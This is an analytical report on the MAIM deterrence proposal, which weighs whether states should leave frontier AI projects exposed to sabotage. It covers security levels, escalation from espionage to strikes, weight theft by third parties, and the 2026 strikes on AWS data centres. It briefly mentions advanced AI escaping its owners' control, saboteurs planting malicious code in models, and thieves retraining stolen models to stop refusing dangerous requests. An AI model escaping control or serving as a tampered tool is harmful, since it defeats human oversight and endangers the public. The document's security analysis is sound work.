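# Objections to leaving frontier AI projects exposed as a deterrence policy

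## What the proposal asks states to leave undefended

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal for keeping rival states from racing each other to dominance in artificial intelligence. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, set it out in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, in a paper called *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper predicts that a state would sabotage a rival's project if it saw the rival close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It proposes using that threat as a deterrent, since states would have little reason to seek dominance if every attempt ended in sabotage.

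The threat of sabotage deters a state only as long as the sabotage would succeed, so the proposal asks states to hold back on hardening. Hardening is any measure that makes an AI project harder to spy on, steal from, sabotage or strike, from better passwords to building underground. Leaving a project exposed means deliberately forgoing some or all of these measures so that a rival can still disable it.

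The proposal's proponents have described it in several places, and their descriptions do not quite match on how much exposure it requires. On one reading a state gives up bunkers, and on another it also stops trying to keep its rival's spies out.

### The parts of a frontier AI project

A frontier AI project trains models that match or exceed the best existing ones. Its most portable asset is the model weights, the learned numbers of a trained model. In *Security*, a conference talk on protecting AI projects, Thiergart (2025) describes weights as massive matrices that developers mostly store in data centres, though she says some researchers still had copies on their laptops.

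Model weights are expensive to produce but cheap to use. A study of model security by the American research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). Somebody who steals the weights has, for practical purposes, stolen the model, and pays only to run it. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure it had before training, but may be able to infer that from the weights.

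The rest of the project is much harder to carry away. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) describe billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are too large and produce too much heat to put underground easily. They think the supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. A project also depends on what its staff know. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, the methods behind advanced models are found in source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads, and a brief conversation is enough to pass some of them on.

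A rival can spy on these parts to learn how far the project has got and where its weak points are. It can steal a copy of the weights or methods, in which case the owner keeps the original but loses the lead. It can also sabotage the project from within, and Thiergart warns that sabotage can be very hard to detect when at first it only makes a system perform somewhat worse than it should. Finally, it can launch a strike to destroy buildings, chips or the power supply. The proponents call any attack meant to disable a rival's AI project a maiming attack, whether it is covert sabotage or a missile.

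### Five levels of security

Most discussion of how well AI projects defend themselves uses a scale that RAND published in 2024. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 routes by which an attacker might steal model weights, among them unpatched software, bribery and outright military takeover. They then sorted attackers by resources and skill, and defined a security level (SL) for each class of attacker:

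- SL1 can likely stop amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random.
- SL2 can likely stop most professionals who are looking for an easy target.
- SL3 can likely stop crime syndicates, well-funded terrorist organisations and disgruntled employees.
- SL4 can likely stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies, the sort that the top cyber powers can mount more than a hundred times a year.
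- SL5 could plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states, of which there are only a handful.

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 requires four and SL5 requires eight. The experts agreed reasonably well about the lower levels but much less about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

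In 2024 RAND judged that SL5, the top level, was not yet attainable and that reaching it would likely take help from the national security community. Laboratories don't publish their levels, but Thiergart informally estimated in May 2025 that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed picture of what SL5 would involve. It is a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force that works with laboratory security staff. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of a thousand people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, a budget of up to $1 billion and years to spend it. It proposes a network with no outside connections, containing separate enclaves for the weights, whose outgoing links are physically too slow to carry the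 weights away. Rooms would be shielded against stray radio emissions. Staff with the most sensitive access would be deeply vetted and work in pairs.

The task force and Nevo both propose the opposite of leaving AI projects exposed. The task force wants laboratories to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, wants the United States to treat the same goal as a national sprint.

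RAND's scale covers protection against the copying of weights, but not against an attacker corrupting the model or shutting it down. This matters for MAIM because a data centre could in principle keep every spy away from its weights and still be defenceless against a missile. Thiergart and colleagues also aim to protect the integrity and availability of the models, yet even they let the choice of building standards depend on whether a laboratory is worried only about theft or about sabotage as well. A project can therefore have a high security level and remain exposed to a maiming attack, at least one that comes from outside the facility. Covert sabotage is different because a saboteur usually needs the same access as a thief, such as a recruited employee, a compromised supplier or a way into the network. Measures that keep out thieves will therefore keep out many saboteurs too.

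### Mutual vulnerability and two kinds of deterrence

The proposal borrows its name and much of its appeal from nuclear strategy. Under Mutual Assured Destruction, each nuclear power can devastate the other even after absorbing a first blow, so neither has anything to gain from striking. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that this works because a nuclear launch is unmistakable, the victim can see it coming and knows who did it, enough of the victim's own weapons survive to retaliate, and the attacker cannot intercept them. Mutual vulnerability is the condition in which each side can do the other serious harm and neither tries to escape it. Strategists who favour it have worried about defences as well as weapons, because a country with a good enough shield might strike first and survive the reply, and a rival that feared this might strike before the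 shield was finished. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences by treaty in 1972 partly to protect first-strike stability, the condition in which neither side gains by attacking first, even in a crisis.

Deterrence by punishment persuades a rival that retaliation for an act will hurt it more than the act helps. Nuclear retaliation is the standard case, and it does not stop missiles already launched. Deterrence by denial persuades the rival that the act will fail. MAIM works mostly by denial, because a state that bids for superintelligence loses the project and whatever it hoped to gain from it. Hendrycks and Khoja do not put it in those words, but they insist that MAIM relies on preemption and does not need retaliation, and they compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

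Exposure matters much more to MAIM than one might guess from the nuclear comparison, because MAIM relies on threats of denial. A state that threatens punishment can aim at anything its rival values, but one that threatens denial has to be able to hit the project itself, so every improvement in the project's defences weakens the threat. Hardening is also a form of deterrence by denial, directed at the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney use the term in that sense when they sketch an alternative in which the United States hardens its projects, hides their progress and promises massive retaliation for any attack on them.

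### From superintelligence to sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* begins with what a rival could do if it alone had superintelligence. As Hendrycks and Khoja restate the case, a state with superhuman AI scientists and engineers could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might find a way to neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces. The advantage lies in how quickly one breakthrough would follow another, so the argument doesn't depend on any particular weapon.

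The proposal treats "intelligence recursion" as the most serious route, meaning AI research and development that AI systems carry out with full autonomy. Wildeford and Delaney object to the whole premise on the grounds that the United States and China may be only months apart in AI. But if research speeds up enough, a lead of a few months could become a very large gap in capability. The same process might also end with nobody in control of the result, which gives even a state's allies grounds for alarm.

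A government facing such a gap would have to rely on its rival's good intentions, and Hendrycks and Khoja think no great power would do so. In their example, an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. A threatened state would look for ways to stop the project, and it would find them because frontier AI development is currently easy to disrupt. The hardware sits in a few conspicuous places, and security at most laboratories is lax. The proponents conclude that something like MAIM already exists, whether or not anyone adopts it as policy.

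The paper arranges the means of disruption as an escalation ladder, from mild to severe. The lowest step is espionage, followed by covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers quietly degrade a training run. The next steps are open cyberattacks on a data centre or the power plants that feed it, and then physical attacks on the data centre. The top step is wider conflict, in which a state threatens things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and Khoja imagine a state that applies increasing pressure to show its growing discomfort and its readiness to go further, so that the rival has several chances to stop before anyone fires a missile.

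AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* lists four measures the paper requests to maintain deterrence: communication and verification between the rivals, better sabotage techniques, data centres in rural areas where an attack would spare civilians, and mutual observation. Remote siting would weaken the moral case against attacking a data centre. The paper adds that states could reach formal understandings not to fortify their data centres, and it cites the limits on missile defence as a precedent. On this analogy, a hardened data centre resembles a shield against nuclear retaliation because its owner could make a bid for dominance and survive the response.

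The analogy is loose. Arms controllers objected to shields over countries, but few objected to concrete around missile silos, which made it harder to destroy a rival's deterrent in a surprise attack. Whether a data centre is more like a shield or a silo depends on what its owner is doing inside it. Proponents answer that a project on the way to superintelligence is itself the offensive move, so protecting it means protecting an attack in preparation, but a government that regards its own project as defensive will disagree.

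Wildeford and Delaney also complain that they cannot tell whether the paper predicts that states will sabotage one another or advises them to keep sabotage possible. As a forecast, MAIM does not require any state to leave anything undefended. AI projects are vulnerable anyway because strong security takes time and money and slows research. Exposure becomes a policy only when a state could close a gap in its defences and decides not to.

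That decision may be getting nearer. Thiergart and colleagues name an AI laboratory approaching fully automated AI research as a primary use for SL5. Hendrycks and Khoja name fully automated AI research as the activity that would most clearly justify sabotage. The security engineers therefore want to protect laboratories at the same stage at which the deterrence theorists want them left open to sabotage.

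### How much the proponents give up

Proponents describe two versions of exposure. In the narrow version, states forgo only physical fortification and still protect their model weights from everyone. In the broad version, they also forgo security against rival intelligence services. Proponents do not use these labels, so each statement has to be classified by its wording.

The paper's call for understandings against fortification fits the narrow version because it concerns buildings, and the missile defence comparison also concerns physical protection. Elsewhere the paper firmly supports security. Its second pillar, nonproliferation, aims to keep dangerous capabilities from rogue actors such as terrorists, and the paper demands protection of model weights for that purpose. Rogue actors are third parties, meaning anyone other than the two deterring rivals, whether another state, a criminal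 or terrorist group, a company or an insider. A demand to keep weights from third parties is compatible with both versions, since it does not settle what to do about the rival.

A post by Hendrycks that accompanied the paper is clearer on this question. He ranks security against terrorists and insiders, which he puts at SL3 or SL4, above security against superpowers, which is SL5. This supports the broad version, but only weakly, because he could rank SL5 lower without rejecting it as a goal, and nobody could have reached it in 2025 anyway.

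The September 2025 reply can support either reading. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend that states avoid hardening their AI development against sabotage "in ways that could be seen as a drastic escalation". That presumably covers burying a data centre under a mountain but not improving passwords, which suggests the narrow reading. But sabotage can be covert, and a sudden move to SL5 during a crisis might also look drastic. The reply ends with the hope of keeping rival projects "visible and vulnerable to each other", and a project is hard to keep visible if its laboratory shuts out foreign intelligence altogether. Inspections could provide some visibility, and Hendrycks and Khoja hope that verification will eventually supplement spying and sabotage as the basis of deterrence, but until then deterrence depends on successful spying.

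The plainest statement of the broad version is in a comment beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article, from an unnamed defender of the paper. The commenter separates the forecast from the recommendation, which asks governments to keep their AI projects vulnerable to one another however the technology develops. The commenter lists "heavily securitized projects that are harder to surveil or steal weights from" among the changes that might erode this vulnerability, and calls the theft of weights "arguably a type of maiming attack" because it narrows the gap between the thief and the leader. If so, a state that secures its weights against a rival is blocking one of the moves on which the deterrent relies. The commenter presents this as a personal view, and it lacks the paper's authority, but it follows the logic of the ladder more consistently than the paper's own remarks on fortification do.

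| Measure | Broad version | Narrow version |
|---|---|---|
| Fortification of data centres | Forgone | Forgone |
| Air defence around them | Forgone | Forgone |
| Dispersal of chips over many sites | Forgone | Forgone |
| Secrecy | Forgone, including much about research progress | Partly forgone: sites and their use are open, weights and methods stay closed |
| Security against rival states | Forgone, at least against their top-priority operations | Kept |
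| Security against criminals and terrorists | Kept | Kept |

Some entries in the table are inferences. Air defence is included because a state that gave up bunkers but surrounded its data centres with interceptors would have the same protection. Dispersal is included because the commenter suggests that states might agree to keep their chips concentrated even after the technology no longer requires it. Secrecy is harder to place because even the narrow version requires a rival to know where the data centres are and roughly what they are doing. Otherwise the rival would not know what to threaten or when.

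A state could also protect its data centres without building anything. It could leave them in plain view and announce that it will answer any attack on them with all-out retaliation. The commenter calls this "effective hardening" and considers it plausible, though destabilising. An agreement that regulated only physical defences, such as concrete and interceptors, would not cover it.

The choice between the versions determines which steps of the ladder remain. If a state adopts the narrow version and then secures its weights to SL5, its rival can still destroy the data centre or attack the power supply. But espionage and covert sabotage, which let a worried state learn what was going on and interfere without starting a war, become very difficult, and the rival is left with satellite pictures and missiles. The broad version keeps these lower steps, but it leaves the country's most important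 laboratory open to a foreign intelligence service, which might copy the weights as well as spoil them.

On RAND's scale, the broad version amounts to stopping at SL3 or SL4. SL4 should defeat most standard state operations, so a rival would get in only by making the project one of its few top priorities, which it would surely do if it believed that superintelligence was close. SL3 would expose the project to routine operations by the leading cyber powers, not only by the rival the policy is meant for.

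Hendrycks and his co-authors intend the arrangement to be temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that it can hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states move to a form of deterrence they can verify. If the SL5 task force keeps to its schedule, the means to end exposure will be available within those same years.

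## Whether an exposed project deters anyone

A state that leaves its AI project exposed gives up some security. In return, its rival, exposed in the same way, is supposed to decide against racing for superintelligence. Three critiques from 2025 give reasons to doubt that it would. The most damaging reason is that sabotage would only delay a project.

### What a state loses by racing

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND made the simplest objection in March 2025, in a commentary called *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, the three point out that halting AI development under threat would bring "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack". If a state loses its programme either way, it may as well race and hope for the best. (Two of the three have since looked for stability by other routes: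 Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, through mutual restraint, and Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, through an AI industry that can absorb attacks.)

Suppose a state would gain V from superintelligence, sabotage would stop it with probability p, and being stopped this way would make it lose C beyond the failure of the bid. A state that holds back gains and loses nothing. A state that races gets, on average, (1 − p)V − pC, so racing is the worse choice only if p is greater than V/(V + C). If C is zero, nothing short of certain failure deters. If V is nine times C, sabotage has to work more than 90% of the time, and if V is ninety-nine times C, more than 99%. The proponents describe the gain as dominance over every other state, so on their own premises V is enormous.

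But C is probably not zero. A bid for dominance uses the same chips as an ordinary AI industry, and Hendrycks and Khoja want states to tie their threats to the riskiest methods, above all intelligence recursion. A state that gave up recursion could keep its data centres, its models and the income from them, all of which it would put at risk by racing. The RAND equivalence therefore holds only if the rival demands an end to the whole programme. Exposure raises both p and C, because an attack on an unprotected data centre is more likely to succeed and does more damage to everything else inside. This seems to be the best case for exposure as a deterrent, though the deterrence would come as much from punishment as from denial.

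Governments may not weigh averages like this. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, grants that cautious leaders might hold back if they were nearly sure of losing a massive investment, even if racing looked better on average. He also expects pressure to race, because leaders who fear that a rival will get there first may accept risks they would normally refuse.

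### Two lists of seven conditions

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear retaliation close to certain, and check AI against each. They judge that AI fails four and that the other three are in doubt. The last column below covers whether leaving projects exposed would help.

| Condition that nuclear deterrence meets | Wildeford and Delaney on AI | Would exposure help? |
|---|---|---|
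| A clear red line | Fails: progress is gradual, with no equivalent of a launch | No |
| Attacks are visible in time | Fails: states might hide projects, and outsiders may misjudge the ones they can see | Partly, by making projects easier to watch |
| The victim knows who attacked | Fails: AI could imitate another country's methods | No |
| The means of retaliation survive a first strike | In doubt: nobody knows what future AI attacks could do | No |
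| Retaliation succeeds | In doubt: a state can rebuild data centres or train elsewhere | Yes |
| Owners keep control of their weapons | In doubt: advanced AI might escape control | No |
| Both sides understand all this | Fails so far | Yes, if both sides announce it |

Exposure mostly helps the attack to succeed. It leaves the question of when to attack almost untouched.

Hendrycks and Khoja complain that critics hold MAIM to the standards of nuclear deterrence, which it was never meant to copy. That complaint has less force against Abecassis, who takes his checklist from work on deterrence in general, including a study by Mazarr. For a threat to deter, he requires that:

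1. nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the red line;
2. the deterring state can monitor the line;
3. it can explain clearly where the line is;
4. others believe it is able to carry out the threat;
5. others believe it is willing to;
6. the threatened cost outweighs the possible gain;
7. the other side responds to costs and benefits.

Abecassis regards the red line as MAIM's biggest weakness. He thinks fully automated AI research is about the last point at which a rival could still react. A state can approach that point in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. Developers often can't predict what their next model will do, and later refinements can make a finished model considerably more capable. Following this progress from outside is even harder for a foreign government, as AI Frontiers also stresses.

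He also finds the argument circular. Proponents say the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, but a state needs to see what its rival is doing before it can threaten to punish a particular step. An agreement on exposure could solve this problem if it let each side watch the other from the start. The narrow version would help less than the broad one, because a rival could see the buildings but not the research.

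### Delay and denial

Abecassis argues that even if a state knows where the line is and sees its rival cross it, an attack would only delay superintelligence, and that delay is a weak deterrent when the rival could gain dominance. He offers three pieces of evidence.

One is how developers train models. They track performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved state (a checkpoint) if something goes wrong. If a saboteur corrupts a training run, developers lose the work since the last good checkpoint, plus the time they take to notice. This argument is convincing for crude interference but less so for the subtle kind that Thiergart warns of, because developers who don't know when the sabotage began don't know which checkpoint is clean. Returning to a checkpoint also wouldn't resolve a problem that Delaney raises in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, which is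 that China could plant malicious code in an American model, or just claim to have done so, and leave its owner unable to trust it for military work.

Abecassis also cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked uranium centrifuges in Iran. By his account, it likely affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. He expects AI hardware to be harder to destroy because it comes in different makes, belongs to different organisations and sits in different places, and because operators who noticed an attack could turn off the power. Stuxnet is a single case, however, and it relied on staying hidden, which limits how much a weapon can break before somebody investigates. An open attack might destroy more. Still, anyone who expects a cyberattack to end a project has to explain why it would work so much better than the most famous example.

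The third piece of evidence comes from tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies through an imagined crisis. In two of them, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, Abecassis often saw the American and Chinese players covertly sabotage each other's projects. Both sides continued, but more slowly. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberwarfare or even missile strikes halted AI development. He concedes that the sample is limited and does not say how many games it includes. The result of an exercise also depends on how much damage its designers allow an attack to do, which is the point in dispute, so the games are better evidence that players keep going after an attack than that real projects could.

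American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which the proponents cite as a precedent, fits his view better than theirs. Hendrycks and Khoja call the action "ongoing", which implies that it has delayed the programme without ending it. The United States could also strike Iran without fear of nuclear retaliation, but neither the United States nor China could count on that if it struck the other.

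### The attack in Bahrain

Until 2026 the debate had no example of a state disabling a large commercial data centre by force. Then, on 1 March, days after the United States and Israel had begun attacking Iran, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the leading cloud computing provider. Two were in the United Arab Emirates and took direct hits. The third, in Bahrain, was damaged by a drone that came down nearby, according to Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*. Across the three sites, the strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water from fire suppression caused further damage. Iranian state media said that the Revolutionary Guards had chosen the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence work, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building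 frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026).

The outlook then worsened. In early March the company expected a "prolonged" recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). By the end of April it expected recovery to take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). During April AWS had lost a second of its "availability zones" in Bahrain, which are groups of data centres with their own power and networks, and the whole Bahrain region had gone offline. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that cruise missiles later hit Bahrain and that Iranian state media announced the site was destroyed. On 15 September AWS said that it could not recover anything stored only in Bahrain and postponed its next update until early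 2027, which suggests an outage of at least nine months or so.

Most of the customers carried on by restoring backups or copying whatever data they could still reach, and moving to AWS data centres in other parts of the world. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that AWS had revenue of $42.2 billion in its second quarter, which put it on course for a record year, and that its parent Amazon plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure.

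Both camps can therefore cite the attacks in Bahrain. Proponents claim that AI hardware is easy to disrupt, and cheap weapons did disable a site for most of a year, beginning with a near miss, and overwhelm a system that AWS had designed to survive the loss of a zone. But the business survived the destruction of the site, which is roughly what Abecassis would predict.

A frontier AI project would probably fall somewhere in between. Its weights are easy to back up, so it need not lose the model. But replacing its computers would be harder than renting a few servers, because a frontier training run needs an enormous cluster, and an AWS partner told Haranas that computing capacity was already scarce. The researchers at Brookings note that training is much less tied to one location than answering users' queries, so a leader with several large sites could move training to another site and turn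 away paying customers to make room. A rival would have to hit most of the large sites at about the same time to stop such a leader.

Bahrain is weaker evidence about deterrence itself, because Iran was attacking buildings in third countries to retaliate in a war that had already begun, not to stop an AI project. The UAE's reaction is better evidence. After its data centres were hit, it began considering underground ones rather than leaving them exposed. The Brookings researchers doubt that concrete, jamming and air defences would reliably protect a site or its power supply against sustained swarms of cheap drones. If they are right, data centres will stay vulnerable whatever their owners do, so a promise not to fortify them would give up little protection and add little deterrence.

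### A lead of six months

How much a delay matters depends on the size of the lead. Suppose a leader is six months ahead, which is about what Wildeford and Delaney estimated in 2025 for the United States' lead over China, and both sides advance at the same pace. An attack that delays the leader by three months leaves it three months ahead, so it still reaches superintelligence first. If the delay is nine months, the leader falls three months behind.

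Exposure changes the outcome only if hardening would have kept the damage below six months. The figures here are invented, but they show the pattern:

| Attacker | Months lost if exposed | Months lost if hardened | Leader's position if exposed | Leader's position if hardened | Does exposure change who is first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3 | 1 | 3 ahead | 5 ahead | No |
| Moderate | 9 | 3 | 3 behind | 3 ahead | Yes |
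| Very strong | 18 | 9 | 12 behind | 3 behind | No |

Leaving a project exposed makes a difference only with attackers of intermediate strength, because a weak attacker can't overtake the leader even if the project is exposed, and a very strong one doesn't need it to be exposed. Nobody can say in advance which case applies. For example, AWS could not tell in March how long its own repairs in Bahrain would take, and an attacker planning from abroad would know less.

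The leader can also strike back, because its rival is exposed too. If each sets the other back nine months, the leader is six months ahead again and both reach superintelligence nine months late. This is more or less what Abecassis saw in the exercises. It would disappoint anyone who wanted the race to end, but the extra months could still be useful for making superintelligence safe or for negotiating.

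Attacks that only delay a project can stop it if they are repeated often enough. Suppose each attack sets the project back three months. If a rival manages one attack a year, the project still makes nine months of progress a year and eventually finishes. If the rival manages one every three months, the project makes no progress. But this works only if the victim remains exposed after the first attack, and the reaction in the UAE suggests that would be hard to achieve.

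This reasoning assumes that a month's lead is always worth the same amount of research, and the proponents' central fear is that this will stop being true. They quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on doing a decade of research in a year, or even in a month. Suppose the milder figure, a tenfold acceleration, applies once a project reaches full automation. If sabotage cut a leader's six-month lead to three months, the leader would still do two and a half years' worth of research, at the old pace, before its rival reached full automation. The attack would have halved the lead in time, but the rival would then be further behind in research than it was before it attacked.

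Acceleration also changes which attacks are worth making. If a saboteur ruins three months' worth of research at the old pace, a project running ten times faster can redo it in about nine days. If the saboteur wrecks the hardware, rebuilding takes as long as it would have before, and the project loses ten months' worth of research at the old pace for every month it waits. So as AI research speeds up, corrupting a training run becomes less useful to a saboteur and destroying buildings becomes more useful, at least until AI speeds up construction as well. This is a problem for the broad version of exposure, because it preserves the milder kinds of sabotage, which a fast-moving project could recover from quickly.

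Delaney nevertheless concludes, as the broad version implies, that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race should want the United States not to pursue SL5, because a rival that can spy and hack is less likely to resort to missiles. He puts about 70% on China coming to believe that a sole American superintelligence would leave it almost powerless, 60% on China then delaying American AI by at least six months, and 60% on the United States then backing down. Multiplied together, these give MAIM about a 25% chance of happening. The figures are one person's guesses. Exposure might raise the second and third by making attacks more effective, but it would not raise the first, so even if the other two became certain, the overall chance would be about 70%.

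One of his reasons for doubt is that China may not attack if it expects to keep up, and it could keep up by stealing weights from an exposed project. The broad version of the policy might therefore prevent sabotage by making theft an easier option. That could well be more peaceful, but it would remove the threat that was supposed to stop the race.

### How far the replies go

Hendrycks and Khoja answer the nuclear comparison by pointing out that a state that acts preemptively does not need forces that could survive a first strike. This resolves Wildeford and Delaney's doubts about whether the ability to retaliate would survive, but their doubts about whether the attack would succeed remain and become more important, because a failed preemptive attack leaves the project running.

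Proponents also say that MAIM doesn't need attribution, because the risk of sabotage deters no matter who the saboteur is. This is right about the decision to start a project, since a government that expects to lose its investment has reason to hold back whether or not it can name the culprit. But proponents also want sabotage to send a warning, and it is hard to see how one attack could be both deniable and a clear signal. The victim may blame a faulty cable or the wrong country, and even if it suspects the right one, it may not know what it is supposed to stop doing.

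Hendrycks and Khoja largely accept that sabotage only delays a rival, but reply that MAIM need not prevent superintelligence to be useful. Even a rival determined to race would have to spend heavily on protection, which would leave less for research, and if it hardened its projects despite every warning, other states would know what it intended. This answers the claim of Abecassis and of the RAND commentary that a committed rival would carry on regardless, provided that slowing the rival is worthwhile in itself. But it supports exposure less than it seems to, because the slowdown comes partly from the cost of hardening, which states avoid if they agree not to harden. Their projects would go faster until somebody attacked them. Exposure does add a clearer warning, since hardening is more suspicious when both sides have promised not to do it.

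The proponents have a good point that deterrence often works without precise red lines. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without saying what would be sufficient, and no rival has taken down the power grid. Similarly, Delaney notes that Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, and that this uncertainty makes Russia more careful. Vagueness may even help against a rival that advances in small steps, because the rival can never be sure that the next step is safe. So the reply meets Wildeford and Delaney's first condition and Abecassis's demand for clear communication. It does not meet his demand that the line be possible to monitor, since a state that makes a vague threat still has to notice what its rival has done. It also does not settle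 whether recursion leaves enough time to act. Abecassis takes seriously the possibility that recursion would be too fast for a rival to respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have it taking months to years.

The power grid example also weakens the case for MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and that China's leaders might rather risk American superintelligence than nuclear war. If a vague American threat has kept rivals from attacking the grid, it should also discourage the cyberattacks on power plants that MAIM's escalation ladder includes, however exposed the data centre is. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms will shift as governments grasp what superintelligence would mean, and that sabotage will then look like self-defence. It may look that way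 to the saboteur, but the government that owns the data centre will decide whether to retaliate, and it may not agree.

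## Whether exposure invites theft by third parties

Anyone with the skill to find a weakness in a laboratory's defences can exploit it. If the United States leaves its leading laboratory within reach of Chinese intelligence, it also leaves it within reach of every other organisation about as capable. The case for exposure considers only two states, each of which leaves its project open to the other and holds back because it has something to lose. The other organisations have made no promise to hold back.

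Under the proposal, China acts carefully because its own data centres are exposed to American retaliation, but that threat does not restrain a thief with no frontier project to lose, whether a state or a gang. The American government could still punish the thief through courts, sanctions or force, but it would first have to notice the theft, which may be hard because copying a model leaves the original in place. The thief also gains a working model, whereas a rival that deters by sabotage needs only the ability to disable the project.

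Washington and Beijing could both keep the bargain while a third government or a criminal gang stole the weights. This objection applies mainly to the broad version of exposure, in which a laboratory forgoes security against rival intelligence services. How serious it is depends on who else could get in, and on whether a laboratory can keep them out while leaving its rival a way in.

### Who would steal the weights

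States outside the bargain probably have the most to gain from theft. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, expects Western AI data centres to tempt both China and Russia, and Russia is a third party if China is the rival in the bargain. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* puts the investment behind a frontier model's weights at hundreds of millions of dollars, and a thief saves all of it. The thief still needs hardware to run the model. Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that most AI hardware is used to run models, and that governments can control hardware more easily than ideas. A state with few advanced chips could use a stolen model in a weapons programme or a hacking campaign, but it could not run millions of copies to do AI research.

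Criminals who stole a frontier model would have a copy that no company monitors, and could train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Some already pay for something similar. According to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), attackers get their AI from cheap open models or from illegal resellers of access to commercial ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Because a frontier model needs expensive machines to run, a gang might make more by selling stolen weights than by using them, and could sell them to anyone.

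An insider doesn't have to break in, and may act for money, out of conviction or under threat. Employees also move between companies all the time and take what they know with them, as Brundage notes, so a rival can acquire a laboratory's methods by hiring its staff.

Terrorists are the least able to steal weights themselves. They would more likely get them from a state, a gang or an insider, or download them after a leak. RAND's 2024 study of weight theft counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. The study points out that guarding particular copies gains nothing once anyone can download the weights. This would also be true of a superintelligent model, though neither leaked model was anywhere near that capable.

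### How well laboratories protect themselves

In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. AI Lab Watch, a site that scrutinises AI companies' safety commitments, concluded that the published policies of three leading developers provide for only SL3 or SL4 even when the models become powerful. It judges OpenAI's "High" standard to be vague and equivalent to SL2 or slightly better. Google DeepMind recommends about SL4 once humans are mostly no longer involved in the research, but stresses that this is only a recommendation.

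Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has been more specific about which attackers it does not expect to stop. The standard that AI Lab Watch examined excludes state programmes that target the company specifically, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and insiders who can request access to the systems that process the weights. AI Lab Watch thinks the last exception greatly weakens the standard, because an outsider can often hack an insider's account and gain the same access. Anthropic says that a later standard will protect its weights against states, but AI Lab Watch doubts that it will be ready in time. So even without a treaty, the industry's plans already resemble the broad version of exposure, and at least ten groups besides states might be able to steal the weights.

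In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral tested Anthropic's defences from outside. Cathedral, founded months earlier by four former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, announced that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through other companies' software for sales, personnel and IT. They reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of systems, but said that it never reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations.

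The two companies disagree about how much the intrusion matters. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the *Washington Post* Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before giving up and going through the suppliers. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. If that is right, the defences around the most valuable assets did better than the headline suggests. But a spy would still want what Cathedral found. Salaries and private messages help identify an employee who might take a bribe, and discussions of unreleased models show what is worth stealing.

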